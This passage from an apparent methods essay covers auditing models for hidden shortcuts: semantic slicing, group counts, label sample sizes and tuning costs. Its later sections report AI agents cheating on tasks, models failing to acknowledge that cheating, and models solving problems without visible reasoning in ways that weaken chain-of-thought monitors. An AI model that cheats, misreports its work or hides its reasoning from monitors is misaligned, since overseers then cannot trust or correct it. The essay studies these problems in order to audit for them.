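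The pattern also has to fit into a short program. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't find shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning.

### Finding the other members of a named group

A description based on a few examples may not hold for similar ones. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a toxicity classifier that wrongly flags a few harmless comments mentioning Muslims. To find out whether the error is systematic, the developer needs many more such comments. A program that searches for "muslim" or "islam" finds some of them but misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

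Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model for the search instead. The user supplies a criterion, which can be a single word. The tool turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text relates to Muslims, and adds a few labelled examples. A language model then answers the question for every text in the dataset. The user can choose a smaller model to save money or edit the question by hand to improve accuracy.

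Yang and colleagues call this semantic data slicing. Its main advantage here is that it selects inputs by the description, regardless of whether the model got them right, which avoids the false conclusion in the stop-sign example. If the classifier's error rate on all the comments about Muslims matches its rate on other comments, the hypothesis fails.

The criterion has to be visible in the input, so SemSlicer could find every picture with water in it, or the equivalent in text, but not "pictures where the water decides the answer". Because it returns a data group, the auditor still has to draw a random sample from the group, make the edit and count how many answers change.

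Mistakes by the language model will lower that count. If 60% of the true members respond to the edit but a tenth of the slice doesn't belong there, only 54% of the slice will respond. These mistakes matter more for estimating how common an effect is than for finding out whether it exists.

### Choosing the number of groups

UNMASK always keeps ten patterns rather than estimating how many groups there are. Nobody tested the rest of the 172 patterns on the classifiers, so the result of nine out of ten is not an estimate of how many shortcuts BERT has. The ranking also favours frequent patterns, so it could leave out a rare shortcut.

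Automatic rules have not done well either. The rule Rai and colleagues used for circuits returned about ten clusters for tasks with two or three variants. GRIFT fixed the number of clusters at two, which became a problem when a third appeared during training. Such rules use only the shape of the clusters, which doesn't show which differences affect the model's answers.

It is better to start with too many groups and use interventions to decide which to merge. For example, the auditor could take the pictures in one cluster that the model labelled "waterbird" and make two separate edits to each, replacing the water with forest and replacing the bird with a landbird.

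| What the cluster contains | Answers that change without the water | Answers that change with a landbird |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures decided by the background | nearly all | almost none |
| Pictures decided by the bird | almost none | nearly all |
| A mixture of the two | some | the others |
| Pictures where the classifier needs both | nearly all | nearly all |
| Pictures where either is enough | almost none | almost none |

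Two clusters with the same response can be merged for this audit, and a cluster with mixed responses needs splitting. Clusters that respond alike may still differ internally, and the circuit transfer tests could check for such differences.

Having too few groups is usually worse than having too many, because a large group can hide a rare mechanism. Suppose the model handles 1% of all inputs by such a mechanism, and they all fall into a group that holds half of the data. They then make up 2% of that group. A random sample of 97 members would contain about two of them on average, but would have a 14% chance (0.98⁹⁷) of containing none.

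But every extra group needs its own labels, and more groups also make the underlying problem harder. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, compared eight training methods on image datasets with up to 16 data groups. With more groups, all the methods had trouble closing the gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

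### What needs redoing for each model

A mechanism label can become wrong after retraining, because the new model may give the same answer in a different way, and the answer alone wouldn't show the change. Labels for the backgrounds in Waterbirds, by contrast, stay valid for every later classifier.

In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava account for this difference by searching for patterns once per task but repeating the screening and the causal test for every architecture and training run. Applying BERT's results to RoBERTa would have given the wrong answer for three patterns. In the attribution experiments, too, most of the pictures selected as risky changed between training runs, and anomaly detectors that worked on Mistral often failed on Llama.

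Some patterns reappear after retraining. The verdicts for each architecture agreed across all three runs, which suggests that models will often learn a strong and simple shortcut again if the data stay the same. This is some evidence that the list of patterns is stable, but little evidence about individual inputs, since two models can both rely on word overlap but for different sentence pairs.

The auditor can reuse the descriptions and edited inputs for each new classifier, because they don't depend on the model. Running a classifier on the original and edited versions of 776 inputs takes 1,552 runs and no human labour. However, with the old edits the auditor can only detect mechanisms that somebody has already described. Even less can be reused for AI agents, because a new model takes different actions and somebody has to read the new records.

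### How many labels an audit needs

Call the share of a group's members that really fit its description the group's *purity*. To estimate a purity p to within a margin E, an auditor needs a random sample of about

n = z² · p(1 − p) / E²

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The worst case is p = 0.5. With a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96.04, so 97 labels. Eight groups need 776. If each label takes ten minutes of an expert's time, that comes to 129 hours, or more than three working weeks for each model.

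A margin of 10 points is fairly loose. Halving it to 5 roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, to 385 per group and 3,080 in total. The 95% confidence level also applies to each group separately, so the chance that all eight estimates fall within their margins is only about 0.95⁸, or 66%. Raising that chance to 95% at the 10-point margin takes about 187 labels per group, or 1,496 in total.

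These figures assume that the auditor samples at random within each group. Reading the most central members, as Wang and colleagues' expert did with GRIFT, helps the auditor describe a group but is a poor measure of its purity. A larger sample does not correct for labels that are wrong in a consistent direction, such as those from faulty edits.

Finding a single case of some behaviour is a different problem. If the behaviour occurs in a share r of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random runs is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

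n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

which is close to 3/r when r is small.

The cheating rates of current AI agents show how widely this number can vary. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the other rates in this table.

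| Model | Cheating rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

The model that shows the behaviour least often therefore takes the most work to audit. If a reader checks 373 runs and finds no instance of the behaviour, its rate is probably below 0.8%, but it could still occur.

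The calculation also assumes that whoever labels the runs recognises every case. If they miss half, the rate they see is 0.4%, and they need 748 runs. Labellers may well miss cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, in which cheating accounted for 37.1% of all passes when the prompt didn't forbid it. Two earlier audits of the same benchmark had found it in 3.4% of successful runs and 0.3% of logs. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but the new audit also examined each of its 1,518 records individually.

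Even that many labels leave only 23 records for each model and prompt, because they cover 22 models, 23 tasks and three versions of the prompt. An estimate from 23 records has a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points.

### How grouping can reduce the number

Most runs in a random sample are ordinary, so sampling from a group where cheating is concentrated can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the overall rate of cheating is 0.8%, and a method puts 5% of all runs into a group that contains three quarters of the cheating. The rate inside the group is then 0.75 × 0.8% / 5%, or 12%, and 24 labels are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a case. An auditor who doesn't know which of eight groups to search can label 24 runs from each, or 192 in total, which is about half the 373 needed with random sampling.

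The remaining quarter of the cheating is now harder to find, because it occurs in 0.21% of the runs outside the group, where a random search would take about 1,400 labels. If those cases come from a different mechanism, the auditor may never see them, even after quickly finding the first kind of cheating.

The assumed concentration, 15 times the overall rate, is also optimistic. In Achara and colleagues' attribution experiments, the riskiest 20% of pictures held between 32% and 74% of the errors, which is 1.6 to 3.7 times the overall rate. Concentrations in that range would reduce 373 labels to between 100 and 233. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because errors in image classifiers differ from cheating by agents.

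Grouping runs by task can help even without a clustering method. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's 25 scenarios come from 11 environments and that testers repeat each variant five times. A model could average a 0.8% cheating rate across the scenarios by cheating in a fifth of its runs on one and never on the others. Fourteen runs on that scenario would give a tester about a 95% chance of seeing the model cheat, but no number of runs on the others would show the cheating.

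### The cost of tuning

Besides getting labels to check the final groups, somebody must choose settings for most grouping methods. Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models to compare methods fairly. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and retrained the best three with three random seeds each. A poor choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%, even when the settings came from a carefully chosen range.

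They used validation data with group labels to pick the best settings, so a method may need no group labels for its training data and still depend on them for its published results. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has no such labels and should expect worse performance than the published results.

Joshi and colleagues also found that tuning takes about 100 times less computation if researchers compare the inferred groups directly with known labels. The usual approach instead trains a second, robust model on the groups from every combination of settings and measures its accuracy. The direct comparison also suits an auditor better, since Just Train Twice showed that good accuracy is possible with badly sorted inputs.

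For mechanism groups, the known labels would have to come from interventions on the audited model. The auditor could label a random sample of inputs through such interventions and use the same labels to judge every setting. Because the labels are attached to the inputs, they remain valid when the clusters change, as long as the model stays the same.

Random samples contain few members of small groups, though. To get 97 members of a group that holds 5% of the inputs, the auditor has to label about 1,940 inputs. The auditor also needs a separate sample for the final check, because the best of 16 settings will score better on the labels used to choose it than on new ones.

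### Labels when models reason less visibly

For language models, the easiest source of mechanism labels has been the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An expert or a second model can read it and note whether the first model solved the problem or copied a leaked answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that see only actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors that read the reasoning.

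That source is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

One such property is how much a model needs to write down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly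 every year. If the two measures are comparable, the increase from 6 to 40 minutes is almost three doublings.

When a model can solve a problem without writing anything, the steps it writes may not be the ones that produced the answer. A label based on those steps could be wrong with no visible sign of the error. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, a trend it predicts will continue, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

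Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable way to label its runs. In tests by AISI, models did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some seem to have thought the action was allowed, so even an honest model can misjudge which group its run belongs to.

Other labels don't depend on what the model writes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable loopholes into computer tasks so that a program can record whether an agent used one. The auditor can run the same tasks on each new model and get new labels without anyone having to read the results. Replacing a leaked answer with a wrong one, as Wang and colleagues did, works in a similar way.

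But someone has to plant the loophole or suspect the leaked answer first, and people have often got their suspicions from the agents' written reasoning. Losing that reasoning would therefore harm the first step, describing a group, more than the test that follows. Clustering could partly make up for the loss, because 20 runs from one group are easier to compare than 20 random ones. The reader would still have to work out what those runs have in common from the agents' actions alone.
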